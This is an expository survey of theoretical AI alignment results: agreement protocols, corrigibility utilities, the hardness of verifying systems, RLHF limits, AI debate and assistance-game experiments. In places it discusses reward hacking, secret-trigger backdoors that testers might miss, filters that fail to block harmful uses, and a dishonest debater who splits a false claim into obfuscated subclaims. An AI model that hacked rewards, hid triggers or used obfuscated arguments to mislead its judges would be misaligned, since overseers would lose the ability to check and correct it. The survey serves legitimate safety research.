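The economist Robert Aumann proved the best-known theorem on the subject in 1976. It shows that two people can't "agree to disagree" if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and have a common prior, meaning that they assigned the same probabilities before either saw any evidence. Once each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the two estimates must be equal, even if neither knows what evidence the other has.

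For example, suppose one of nine numbered spice jars is empty, with each equally likely. Curry needs jars 3 and 4. The cook knows which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the empty jar, and the robot knows which of the groups 1–4, 5–8 and 9 contains it. The empty jar is actually jar 1. The cook and the robot take turns stating the probability that curry is impossible.

1. The cook says 1/3, because curry needs one of her three jars.
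2. The robot says 1/2, because curry needs two of its four jars.
3. The cook says 1/3 again. The robot's answer shows her that the empty jar is one of jars 1–4, but she knew that already.
4. The robot changes its estimate to 1/3. If jar 4 were empty, the cook would have worked this out from the robot's answer and said 1.

They now agree, although neither has mentioned a jar.

*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that two agents with a common prior agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after about 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of how many states of the world are possible. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 2,000 messages, ignoring constant factors. Aaronson had expected to prove that such conversations must sometimes be extremely long.

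Agreement takes a limited number of messages because each one improves accuracy. Whoever speaks next knows both their own evidence and the other's latest estimate, so their average squared error is lower than the other's by the average squared gap between the two estimates. As long as gaps above 0.1 have a probability of at least 5%, each message reduces the average squared error by at least 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005. The error can't start above 1, so there can be at most 2,000 such messages.

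Aaronson concluded that complexity "is not a major barrier to agreement", but the result depends on allowing small differences and occasional failures. *The Communication Cost of Agreement* points out that if two people each hold n bits of private information, exact agreement takes 2n bits in the worst case.

### Many agents and many objectives

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, generalized this model and came to a much more pessimistic conclusion. The generalized model has:

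- N agents, who can be people or AI systems
- M objectives, each with D possible states of the world and a function f that gives every state a score between 0 and 1
- a prior for each agent and objective, which may differ from the other agents' priors
- private information that lets each agent rule out some of the states.

The agents agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents i and k,

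Pr( |Eᵢ[f] − Eₖ[f]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ,

where Eᵢ[f] is the score that agent i expects, given its own prior and everything it has learned. In the training of a language model, the objectives might be helpfulness, honesty and privacy, and the messages might be ratings from human labellers and AI systems.

The prior distance ν measures how far apart two agents' initial probabilities are. If the cook gives curry and soup 50% each and the robot gives them 90% and 10%, ν is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

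All the agents use the same f, so they can disagree about which state the world is in but not about how good a state is. The model can represent two guests who want different dishes by giving each guest a separate objective, but the agents' agreement on how much each guest would enjoy curry doesn't settle what to cook.

### A lower bound for every method

Nayebi proves that, for some objectives and priors, every method of communication needs a number of bits at least proportional to

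M · N² · log(1/ε).

With 10 objectives, 3 agents and ε = 0.01, the bound is 10 × 9 × log₂100, or about 600 bits, ignoring constants. This is about one line of plain text (75 characters).

An earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), gives a proof. For each objective, every agent receives a private random number, and f is the sum of these numbers, suitably scaled. An agent who receives t bits about another's number can narrow it down to one of at most 2ᵗ parts of its range. The parts must be small enough for the agent to predict the sum to within ε, so t must grow in proportion to log(1/ε). The numbers are independent across objectives, so the number of bits required is multiplied by M. All the agents in this example have a common prior, so this requirement doesn't come from differing priors.

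The factor N² comes from adding up the bits for every pair of agents. This seems to overcount, because one message can help many pairs. With 100 agents, this sum exceeds 20,000 bits per objective. But 99 of the agents could round their numbers and send them to the hundredth, who adds them up and sends everyone the total. Fourteen bits per message are enough, so this takes about 2,800 bits. For the problems in this proof, the number of bits therefore grows only slightly faster than N. The dependence on M is unaffected.

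### Where the number of states comes in

A stronger bound in Nayebi's 2026 version includes the number of states:

M · N² · (D·ν + log(1/ε)).

This bound applies to a narrower class of methods. Each bit may change the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a fixed factor, so no short message can reveal much. The agents must also reach agreement by first reconciling their beliefs into a common prior over all the states.

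The kitchen with 30 yes/no features has about a billion states. If ν is 0.1 and there are 10 objectives and 3 agents, the bound is about 9.7 billion bits, or 1.2 gigabytes, ignoring constants. With 60 features, it is about a billion times larger.

Nayebi also describes a method that always works.

1. For each objective, the agents pass their current estimates around the network. Until they agree, every N messages or so allow at least one agent to rule out something new.
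2. After at most about N²·D messages, the agents have learned enough for their beliefs to be consistent with a common prior.
3. They adopt this prior and continue with a version of Aaronson's procedure, with a stricter δ so that all the pairs are likely to agree on all the objectives.

The total is at most about

M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²·δ²)

messages. In the 30-feature example with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is nearly 9 trillion, whereas the general lower bound is 600 bits. Nayebi describes the bounds as closely matched, but this is true only of the first term and only for the narrower class of methods. Another method might avoid the dependence on D. Building a common prior is a very demanding way to agree, since a cook and a robot can agree that guests will like the curry without agreeing on the probability of a power cut.

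### Agents with limited computing power

These bounds assume the agents can do any calculation instantly. Nayebi also analyses agents who can only score individual states and draw random samples from one another's beliefs, and whose messages contain some noise. The bound on the method's running time is then exponential in N²·D. For two agents, ten states and ε = 0.1, this bound includes a factor of at least 400⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁴.

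This is an upper bound on the time one method takes, so it doesn't show that agents need this long to agree. The same limitation applies to Nayebi's most striking example, in which two agents with a common prior have to agree on one objective to within 0.5, with a failure probability of 0.5. The formula gives far more steps than there are atoms in the universe, but the agents could agree without exchanging any messages if both ignored their evidence and said 0.5.

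Aaronson had noted this trivial solution and so set a stricter test, which Nayebi generalizes. An observer with unlimited computing power must be almost unable to distinguish the conversation from one between perfect Bayesians. The enormous number is what one way of passing that test requires.

### Rare events and reward hacking

Nayebi proves an exponential lower bound for methods that rely on sampling. Suppose the cook thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of a gas leak, the robot thinks there is no chance of one, and their beliefs are otherwise the same. If the robot learns about the cook's beliefs only by sampling from them, it needs about a million samples to have a good chance of seeing the gas leak once. In general, finding a difference of ν in probability takes about 1/ν samples. Nayebi chooses priors that differ by only about e^(−D), where D is the number of states, so the number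 of samples needed grows exponentially with D. With 50 states, it is about 5 × 10²¹.

From this, Nayebi concludes that "reward hacking is globally inevitable". Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend, as the vacuum robot did. The theorem is much narrower, and its proof doesn't involve choosing actions or optimizing a reward. It shows that for any method of this type, there is a pair of priors so similar that the method needs a huge number of samples before the conversation starts.

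To conclude that reward hacking will happen, we also have to assume that the reward is wrong in some state nobody sampled, that the agent can reach that state, and that it gains by doing so. These assumptions are plausible for a capable agent, which may seek out situations that would almost never arise by chance. But the conclusion then depends mainly on them, so "inevitable" seems too strong.

The exponential growth comes from the event's rarity, not directly from the number of states. Finding a one-in-a-million event takes about a million samples, whether the kitchen has 50 states or 2⁶⁰. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so an event with probability e^(−50) can change the average score by at most e^(−50). Missing such an event matters only if its harm is too great to fit on that scale or if an agent can cause it on purpose.

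Nayebi advises concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety. This is sensible even if reward hacking is not inevitable. For example, engineers can test the robot in a simulated gas leak rather than wait for one to turn up in a random sample.

### Is there no free lunch?

Nayebi interprets the general lower bound as a "no free lunch" principle that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable", however much computing power is available. But the bound grows only linearly with the number of objectives, M. For a million independent objectives, three agents and ε = 0.01, it is about 60 million bits, or 7.5 megabytes, about the size of a few photographs.

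The bound becomes exponential only if there are exponentially many independent objectives. Nayebi's example is a separate objective for every state, which would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ bits in the kitchen with 60 features. But nobody could have formed that many independent values, since a life of 80 years lasts only 2.5 billion seconds. People can have opinions about an enormous number of situations because those opinions follow from a much smaller number of concerns, and the lower bound does not grow with the number of objectives in the same way when the objectives are related. The theorem is therefore a good argument against treating every situation as a separate value, but it doesn't show that human values are too numerous to communicate.

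Agreement also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose dinner tastes right only if either the cook or the robot salted it, but not both. Each knows what they did and thinks there is a 50% chance that the other added salt, so both put the chance of a good dinner at 50%. They agree immediately, even though combining what they know would tell them whether the dinner is good. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the conditions under which an agreed estimate is approximately correct as an open question.

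Good decisions also don't always require agreement on the numbers. If the cook expects curry to score 0.9, the robot expects it to score 0.6 and both expect soup to score 0.5, they can agree to make curry. Nayebi replies that the model covers such cases, because f can indicate whether an action is optimal. This makes agreement more useful, but evaluating f then means working out which action is best, which can itself be a hard planning problem.

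Another objection is that people are not perfect Bayesians. Nayebi agrees but argues that perfect Bayesians are the best case, so anything that is hard for them will be at least as hard for real people and AI systems. This is right about the agents' abilities, but the bounds are worst-case results, and real systems can also use shortcuts that the model excludes. For example, a robot that adopts the cook's estimate to the nearest hundredth needs only seven bits per objective, but in the model this doesn't count as agreement because the robot has to arrive at the number by updating its own beliefs.

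People also tend to cling to their opinions. In the earlier version, Nayebi replies that the AI system is trying to learn an objective the person already prefers, which gives that person a reason to cooperate. That version also lists conditions that would make agreement easier to reach. One is that beliefs have a simple structure, such as many independent features. Another is that AI systems trained mostly on human data may start with priors close to people's own.

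### Agreement from a track record

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a record of past predictions. In its example, a doctor discusses one patient after another with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

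The model and the doctor must both be calibrated. For example, about 70% of the patients to whom the model gives a 70% chance of recovery should recover. This must also hold among just the patients for whom the doctor has just given a particular estimate. The doctor's predictions must meet the same requirements, with the roles reversed. If both round their estimates to one of ten values, there are only 100 combinations to check at each stage of the conversation, however many states the world has.

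Collina and colleagues prove that, over a long enough series of patients, two calibrated parties agree to within ε in all but a fraction δ of cases after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, the same rate as Aaronson's. If they only have to agree on what to do, each can name the action that seems best, and 1/(εδ) rounds are enough. They agree in this sense when each thinks the other's choice is at most ε worse than their own.

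The table compares the results for two parties, one objective, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a billion states, leaving out constants.

| Result | What the parties need | Messages or rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | A common prior | 2,000 |
| Nayebi's general method | Any priors | About 4 billion |
| Collina and colleagues, estimates | Calibrated predictions | 2,000 |
| Collina and colleagues, actions | Calibrated predictions | 200 |

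The number of rounds grows only in proportion to the number of parties. The final predictions are more accurate than either party's first ones, and longer conversations bring larger improvements, but the final predictions are not always as accurate as they could be. In the salt example, both parties are perfectly calibrated at 50%, and the conversation ends there.

These results suggest that the factor D in Nayebi's stronger bound comes from building a common prior, not from agreement in general. But Collina and colleagues, unlike Nayebi, require both parties to learn the actual outcome after every conversation. A cook who learns each evening whether the guests liked dinner meets this requirement, but it can't be met when the question is whether an AI system's advice will cause harm in ten years.

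The guarantee also allows failures in a fraction δ of cases, and the evening of the gas leak could be one of them. An efficient algorithm can calibrate any predictive model in this way, but the doctor's calibration remains an assumption.

### A small set of values

In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi recommended responding to the lower bounds by reducing the number of objectives, using either a few values chosen for a particular job, such as coding, or a few that almost everyone shares. The main candidate is corrigibility, which means that an AI system accepts correction and shutdown.

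Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, defines five utilities in order of priority:

1. waiting for a person's approval
2. keeping the off switch working
3. saying only what is true
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task.

The system maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a safety violation. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 and the task reward lies between −1 and 1. Waiting for approval scores 1 and acting without it scores −1, so with a weight of 10, acting without approval lowers the total by 20 points. Truthfulness, caution and the task can together add back at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19.

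Nayebi proves that this works in a version of the partially observable off-switch game where the assistant also sends messages. With suitable weights, every optimal policy waits for the person's decision, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. If the system has learned the utilities imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the size of the errors. The result follows partly from the setup, since the first utility directly rewards waiting. The proof's main contribution is showing that the five utilities are compatible and how far apart their weights must be.

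Nayebi proves that a system's being corrigible doesn't imply that it is beneficial, or the reverse. The theorem guarantees that the person is no worse off on average, assuming that shutting down is harmless on average and that she stops the assistant whenever her evidence suggests that this is better than letting it act. A cook who approves everything doesn't get this guarantee, even if the robot asks before adding peanuts.

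With two agents, five objectives and ε = 0.01, the general lower bound is about 130 bits. With a million objectives it is still only a few megabytes, so the bound is a weak reason to choose only five. A better reason is that people can more easily agree on five priorities and test whether a system follows them.

A short list of values also doesn't reduce the number of states. The system still has to recognize an irreversible action in every situation it meets, including rare ones. Nayebi accepts that learning the five utilities accurately remains a problem of collecting the right data and generalizing from it. A robot whose training never included a gas leak may not recognize that lighting the hob during one is irreversible.

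## Proofs about checking whether a system is aligned

A short list of priorities like Nayebi's is useful only if people can check that a system follows it. In verification, a checker receives a finished system and a specification, such as "never serve peanuts to an allergic guest", and must determine whether the system could ever violate that specification. This differs from finding a system that behaves well, because a designer can satisfy the peanut rule by keeping peanuts out of the kitchen, while the checker has to judge whatever system it receives.

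### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly tell for every program whether it has that behaviour.

To see why, suppose a checker could tell whether any robot program ever serves peanuts. For any program P, we can write a robot program that first simulates P and then serves peanuts. This robot serves peanuts if and only if P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

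The theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, always answers and is always right, but not a checker for a restricted class of programs. If every loop in a program has a fixed limit, for example, the program always stops, and a checker can try each possible input. A checker can also be designed to reject some safe programs along with all the unsafe ones. One that approves only programs with no instruction to fetch peanuts will reject some harmless robots, but engineers can write programs that it approves.

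Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. This is little help in practice, because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states.

### Neural networks

A standard neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then stops, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it either. But checking such a network can still be intractable. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs or 0, whichever is larger. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete.

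The difficulty is easiest to see when every input is 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", because we can then turn any 3-SAT problem into a network.

1. For each constraint, add a unit that outputs 1 if the constraint fails and 0 otherwise. For "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", the unit computes max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂).
2. Add a final unit that computes max(0, 1 − F), where F is the number of failed constraints. It outputs 1 only if they all hold.
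3. Let an output of 1 mean that the robot serves peanuts.

The robot serves peanuts in some situation exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore NP-complete, and deciding whether the robot is always safe is coNP-complete.

Some architectures are even harder to check. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues about a simplified kind of transformer, the architecture behind language models. Verifying simple properties of these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, which rules out a fast general algorithm even if P = NP. The paper also cites a proof by Agarwal that checking alignment properties is undecidable for architectures that can run any program, as Rice's theorem would suggest.

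### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that verification becomes intractable just as AI systems become powerful enough to need it. The paper measures a system's expressiveness by a number m. The paper's definition refers to m inputs, but its theorems need m yes/no features, which describe 2ᵐ situations. The error rate is the share of situations in which the system acts unsafely.

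Yao first assumes that the level of risk people accept approaches zero as systems become more capable. It follows that the acceptable error rate also approaches zero, but this adds little to the assumption.

The main theorem is that checking whether the error rate is at most ε is coNP-complete when ε is below 2⁻ᵐ. The proof turns a logical formula with m variables into a system that acts safely exactly when the formula is true. Checking that the system is always safe therefore means checking that the formula is true for every combination of values, which is a standard coNP-complete problem. A second theorem about "robust" verification uses the same reduction.

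This part of the paper is right, but Yao also concludes that verification takes exponential time, which doesn't follow even if P ≠ NP. That conclusion requires a stronger assumption, such as the exponential time hypothesis. The 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in October 2026 disproved that hypothesis.

The theorem also covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, which are so small that a single unsafe situation exceeds them. Yao applies it to error rates of one in a million and one in a billion, but 2⁻ᵐ is below one in a million when m is 20 and below one in a billion when m is 30. The proof therefore stops covering any fixed tolerance as systems become more expressive. It may still be hard to decide exactly whether a system meets a tolerance when its error rate is very close to the limit, but random testing gives an approximate answer. If a system fails more often than once in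 a million situations, three million random tests have at least a 95% chance of catching a failure.

Yao replies that average error rates are misleading because capable systems search for edge cases. This argument is a good reason to worry about rare failures, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

The paper describes a sharp change from easy to hard at about m = log₂n. If n is the length of the system's description, this can't be right unless P = NP. When n is 1,000, the supposed threshold is 11 features, or 2,048 situations, and a checker can go through them all. Even with 2 log₂n features, there are only about n² situations.

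Another theorem concerns how rare safe systems are. If a situation is described by m yes/no inputs, there are 2^(2ᵐ) ways to assign a yes/no output to every situation. If only one of them is safe, it makes up a fraction 2^(−2ᵐ) of the total, or about 10⁻³⁰⁸ when m is 10. This rarity would matter if designers chose systems at random, but it doesn't show that a safe system is hard to design, because every exactly specified function is equally rare, including easy ones. For example, a lamp might have ten switches and need to light exactly when the first one is on. Only one of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions does this, but an electrician could wire it in minutes.

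Yao also claims that robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero, meaning that random weights produce one with probability zero. According to the proof, an arbitrarily small change in the weights can make any safe network unsafe. This is false for a network whose outputs stay well below the threshold for unsafe behavior. If a robot serves peanuts only when a score exceeds 10, and no situation produces a score above 2, small changes in the weights won't make it dangerous. The paper extends the claim to every positive error tolerance, but in its own experiment 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies had an error rate of at most 1%.

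A theorem about learning from finite data relies on the same measure-zero claim. According to another theorem, training almost never reaches a perfectly safe system, but this result depends on the assumption that training paths avoid small targets. That assumption may fail because training has a direction, much as a marble in a bowl rolls toward a single point wherever it starts.

The first of two theorems about alignment techniques is that, for any list of techniques, there is a system that none of them can make safe. This is false, because a technique that replaces every system with one that does nothing would make them all safe. The second theorem covers only techniques that preserve a system's capabilities. In its construction, a secret key determines which inputs cause a catastrophe. But about half of all inputs would cause one, so ten random tests would almost certainly reveal the danger.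 A single secret password would be a better trigger, since testers might never find it.

Yao also states, without proof, that verifying a safety mechanism is undecidable. This must refer to a different kind of system, because every problem in coNP is decidable. A final theorem, which is true but unrelated to computing time, is that the demands of enough people can rule out every option, for example if one guest vetoes all dishes with meat and another vetoes all dishes without it.

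The result that survives applies to a checker that must assess arbitrary systems and can't allow a single failure. Yao infers that developers must limit capability, accept unverifiable risk or find new approaches to safety. But developers could choose designs that are easy to check instead of building arbitrary systems.

### The RLHF trilemma

Most developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce responses that score well on a reward model trained on people's comparisons. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, claim that no RLHF system can have all three of these properties:

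- ε-representativeness: the estimate of how much people value the system's policy, on average, is within ε of the truth
- polynomial tractability: training needs only a polynomial number of samples and computing steps
- δ-robustness: if an attack or a change in circumstances disturbs the system, the average value stays above a minimum, V_min, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The paper claims to prove an exponential lower bound on the computation needed to be both representative and robust, but it contains only an "Informal Trilemma Statement" and no proof. The formula for the bound includes an undefined quantity, κ, and the bound gets smaller as the population grows, although the paper argues that larger populations make the problem harder.

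With these definitions, the claim is false. A system that always does nothing has all three properties if V_min is no higher than the average value of doing nothing. If values range from 0 to 1, a random sample of about 18,000 people is enough to estimate that average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion.

The definition of representativeness also doesn't capture diversity. If 90% of the guests love curry and 10% can't eat it, a robot that always makes curry counts as representative as long as it correctly estimates the guests' average satisfaction.

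The paper's practical concern is more convincing. Sahoo and colleagues report that developers typically collect 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons from people with similar backgrounds, and estimate that representing the whole world would take 10 to 100 million. Collecting that many would be expensive, but it isn't an exponential barrier.

### Is alignment unsolvable?

In November 2026, Großmann used hardness results, including Yao's, to argue that alignment is "not solvable". By this, Großmann means nobody can generally guarantee that a complex system will meet even a precise target in every situation it might encounter. Großmann also relies on the limits of training and monitoring. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2026) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that external filters can't efficiently block all harmful uses of some language models. Even a system that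 fails only once in a million uses will fail 1,000 times a day if people use it a billion times a day.

Großmann concedes that these are worst-case results, that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify, and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Großmann discusses a proposal to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier, but objects that the proposal's guarantees are only as good as the model and the specification.

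The conclusion is therefore much narrower than the word "unsolvable" suggests. A robot might behave well in every situation even if nobody can prove it, and a proof may be feasible if the robot has a fixed menu. The argument is stronger against the idea that developers can certify alignment once and then stop monitoring.

### Debate

A checker can decide harder problems with help from competing AI systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's model, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power. A judge alone can decide problems in P, and a judge with one adviser who supplies proofs can decide problems in NP. The paper proves that with two debaters who play optimally, a suitable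 judge can decide any problem in PSPACE.

One example is counting prime numbers. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses which half to challenge. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | How she splits it | True counts |
|---|---|---|---|
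| 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Alice is now committed to claiming that 15 is prime. The judge checks 15, and Bob wins. If her first answer had been six, she could have split the count correctly every time, and Bob would have had nothing false to challenge. Each round halves the range, so for all numbers of up to 100 digits the debate takes only about 330 rounds. The judge only has to check some additions and test one number.

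The larder problem is also in PSPACE, so debate could help a judge determine whether making only tea is the best the robot can do. But debate only makes hard answers easier to check, so the debaters would still have to solve the larder problem themselves.

Whether debate works in practice depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In a small test, two programs debated which digit an image showed. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% when the programs chose them.

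### Debaters with limited computing power

To refute Alice, Bob must know how many primes there are in each range, and for 100-digit numbers no computer could count them one by one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, 2023) designed debates that an honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is.

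Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit of s logic gates can solve a problem, the judge needs to read at most about log₂s + 3 bits. For a billion gates, this is about 33 bits, most of which encode the location of the alleged mistake.

Doubly-efficient debate can also handle judgements that vary from person to person. Alice might claim that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in a study. If Bob objects, the judge asks enough raters to check that figure. The method is efficient only if small changes in people's answers can't add up to a large change in the conclusion.

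The main limitation is that Alice must be able to write out a complete argument that people could check step by step. A recursive debate avoids this requirement, because Alice states only a few subclaims and expands whichever one Bob challenges. But she can exploit the "obfuscated arguments problem". If she splits a false claim into 1,000 difficult subclaims, exactly one of which is false, Bob may know there is a mistake but be unable to find it, and he loses if he challenges the wrong subclaim.

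*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to address this. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim. Alice, the prover, then picks one subclaim and argues that his probability is too high or too low. In the example, Bob can give each subclaim a probability of 99.9%, which implies that about one of them is false. If Alice doesn't know which one either, she can't show that any of his probabilities is wrong. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with computing effort comparable to hers.

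An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't change the conclusion much. If her argument needs all 1,000 of its subclaims and all of them are true, Bob can still cast doubt on the whole argument by giving each one a probability of 99.9%, and she can correct him by only 0.1 percentage points at a time. She would do better with an argument that still works if a few of its subclaims fail. The method therefore rejects some correct arguments, which seems reasonable given that it also rejects obfuscated ones. A July 2026 version fixes an error in the original preprint's main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

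### Judges as black boxes

These methods use two debaters because human judgement is a black box. A checker can ask people questions, but it has no code for how they reach their answers. A second debater isn't necessary for precisely defined problems in PSPACE, because the theorem IP = PSPACE shows that one untrusted prover can convince a fast judge of the right answer if the judge can ask random questions. This doesn't hold in general when the calculation depends on a black box.

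Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally capable systems, one of which tells the truth. They designed single-prover methods for calculations whose result doesn't change if a small share of the human judgements are wrong, so the judge can rely on spot checks. If at least 1% of the judgements behind a report are false, 300 random checks will find one about 95% of the time.

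Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no method of this kind can work for every calculation, citing a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. Suppose a menu is safe only if all 10,000 of its ingredients are. If one ingredient is bad, checking 300 at random would miss it 97% of the time. Safety questions often have this form, so debate may still be necessary for them.

Human judges also make mistakes. Irving and colleagues worry that judges will reject good arguments against something they already believe, and suggest using several judges, training them, or identifying the questions on which people judge badly. A majority vote helps if the judges' errors are independent, but not if they share a misconception. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some set of questions. In their theorems, human judgement is the standard of correctness,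 so if every judge believes that peanut oil is safe for people with peanut allergies, an honest debater cannot win by saying that it isn't.

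## Experiments: what approximate methods achieve

In tests from 2018, standard exact planning for an assistance game ran out of memory when there were four possible goals. By 2025, an approximate method had trained a useful assistant for a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

### Skipping the decision rules

The POMDP version of an assistance game is large because the coordinator must choose among |A_H|^|Θ| decision rules for the human. Malik and colleagues showed that a planner doesn't need to consider them.

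Their method plans backwards from the end of the game. A robot plan σ consists of an action a_R to take now and a follow-up plan σ[a_H] for each action the human might take. By the time the planner considers σ, it has already calculated the value V of every follow-up plan in every state, where the state includes the goal. It can therefore work out what each of the human's actions is worth to her:

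Q(a_H) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · V(s′, σ[a_H]),

where the sum is over the possible next states s′. She knows her goal, so she picks the action with the highest Q, and the value of the plan is

V(s, σ) = R(s) + γ · max Q(a_H).

A step like this, which calculates the value of a situation from the values of what can follow, is a Bellman update. If the robot plans to respond to tomatoes with more tomatoes and to anything else with bread, a cook who wants tomato soup does best by making tomatoes. The planner can then ignore every decision rule in which she does something else.

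Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting plan is still optimal and that the time and memory needed for each planning step fall by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|. They tested the method on a cooking game in which the person and the robot each add one ingredient or wait at every step. The table gives the time needed to find the best plan with two ingredients.

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
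|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster, although it reduces the number of options per step only by a factor of 27, from 81 to 3. The reduction compounds as plans get longer. Before discarding inferior plans, the standard method has to consider 81⁴, or about 43 million, two-step plans, while the modified method considers 81.

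The number of robot plans still grows very quickly, and the modified method has about 1.6 million three-step plans to consider in the same game. For larger games, Malik and colleagues therefore added their update to approximate planners, such as one that calculates values only for a sample of possible beliefs. Given an hour and a game with five ingredients, the standard version found no plan that earned anything. The modified version reached the maximum value with five, six and seven ingredients. The largest game they solved had about 10 billion states.

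In the best plans, the person's actions teach the robot what she wants. In one game, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. If the person wants soup, she prepares tomatoes, and if she wants a sandwich, she waits. Waiting would waste a turn if she were alone, but here it lets the robot infer that she doesn't want soup. Pairs who played this way always made the right dish. When the person acted as if she were alone, and the robot interpreted her actions accordingly, they made the wrong dish up to half the time.

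In simulations with four recipes, pairs of cook and robot succeeded more than 90% of the time if the cook taught, even if she sometimes made mistakes. If she didn't teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time, or 40% if she also made mistakes. How the researchers had trained the robot mattered much less. The benefit therefore depends mainly on whether real people teach.

A pilot study with 12 people gives only weak evidence that they do. The robot trained on the assistance game did clearly better than the alternative only when there were five recipes, although ten of the 12 participants preferred it. The researchers had also told participants which robot was designed on the assumption that they would teach it.

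### A building task with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

No computer can store a separate probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to do so in a game based on Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person and an assistant build a house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where each position holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the person can see the blueprint. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the house closer to the blueprint and loses 1 point if it takes the house further from it. The assistant has more than 20,000 possible actions.

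Laidlaw and colleagues start with a fixed model of how people build, so only the assistant's policy is left to find. Their algorithm extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can calculate the result of any move, but an assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks are correct. The AssistanceZero network therefore has four outputs:

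- which actions look promising for the assistant
- how much reward the pair can still expect
- how likely each block type is at each position in the blueprint
- what the person will probably do next.

To choose an action, the assistant runs many short simulations.

1. It picks an action for itself that has done well in earlier simulations or that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried.
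2. It draws an action for the person from the network's predictions.
3. It calculates the next state and the average reward, given the predicted blueprint.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined before, and uses the network's estimate of the reward from there on.
5. It updates the average value of every action along the way.

The assistant then favours the actions that the simulations tried most often. After a batch of play, the researchers train the network to match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the person's actions and the true blueprint. They repeat the process with the improved network.

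The third output makes the number of goals manageable. Its 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities are enough to calculate the average reward for placing a block, because that reward depends only on what the blueprint shows at that position. They would not be enough if blocks were valuable only in certain combinations, as rice might be useful to a cook only with coconut milk.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that learns directly from rewards by trial and error. They tested each assistant with a simulated person in 1,000 games, using houses the assistant had not seen in training.

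| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
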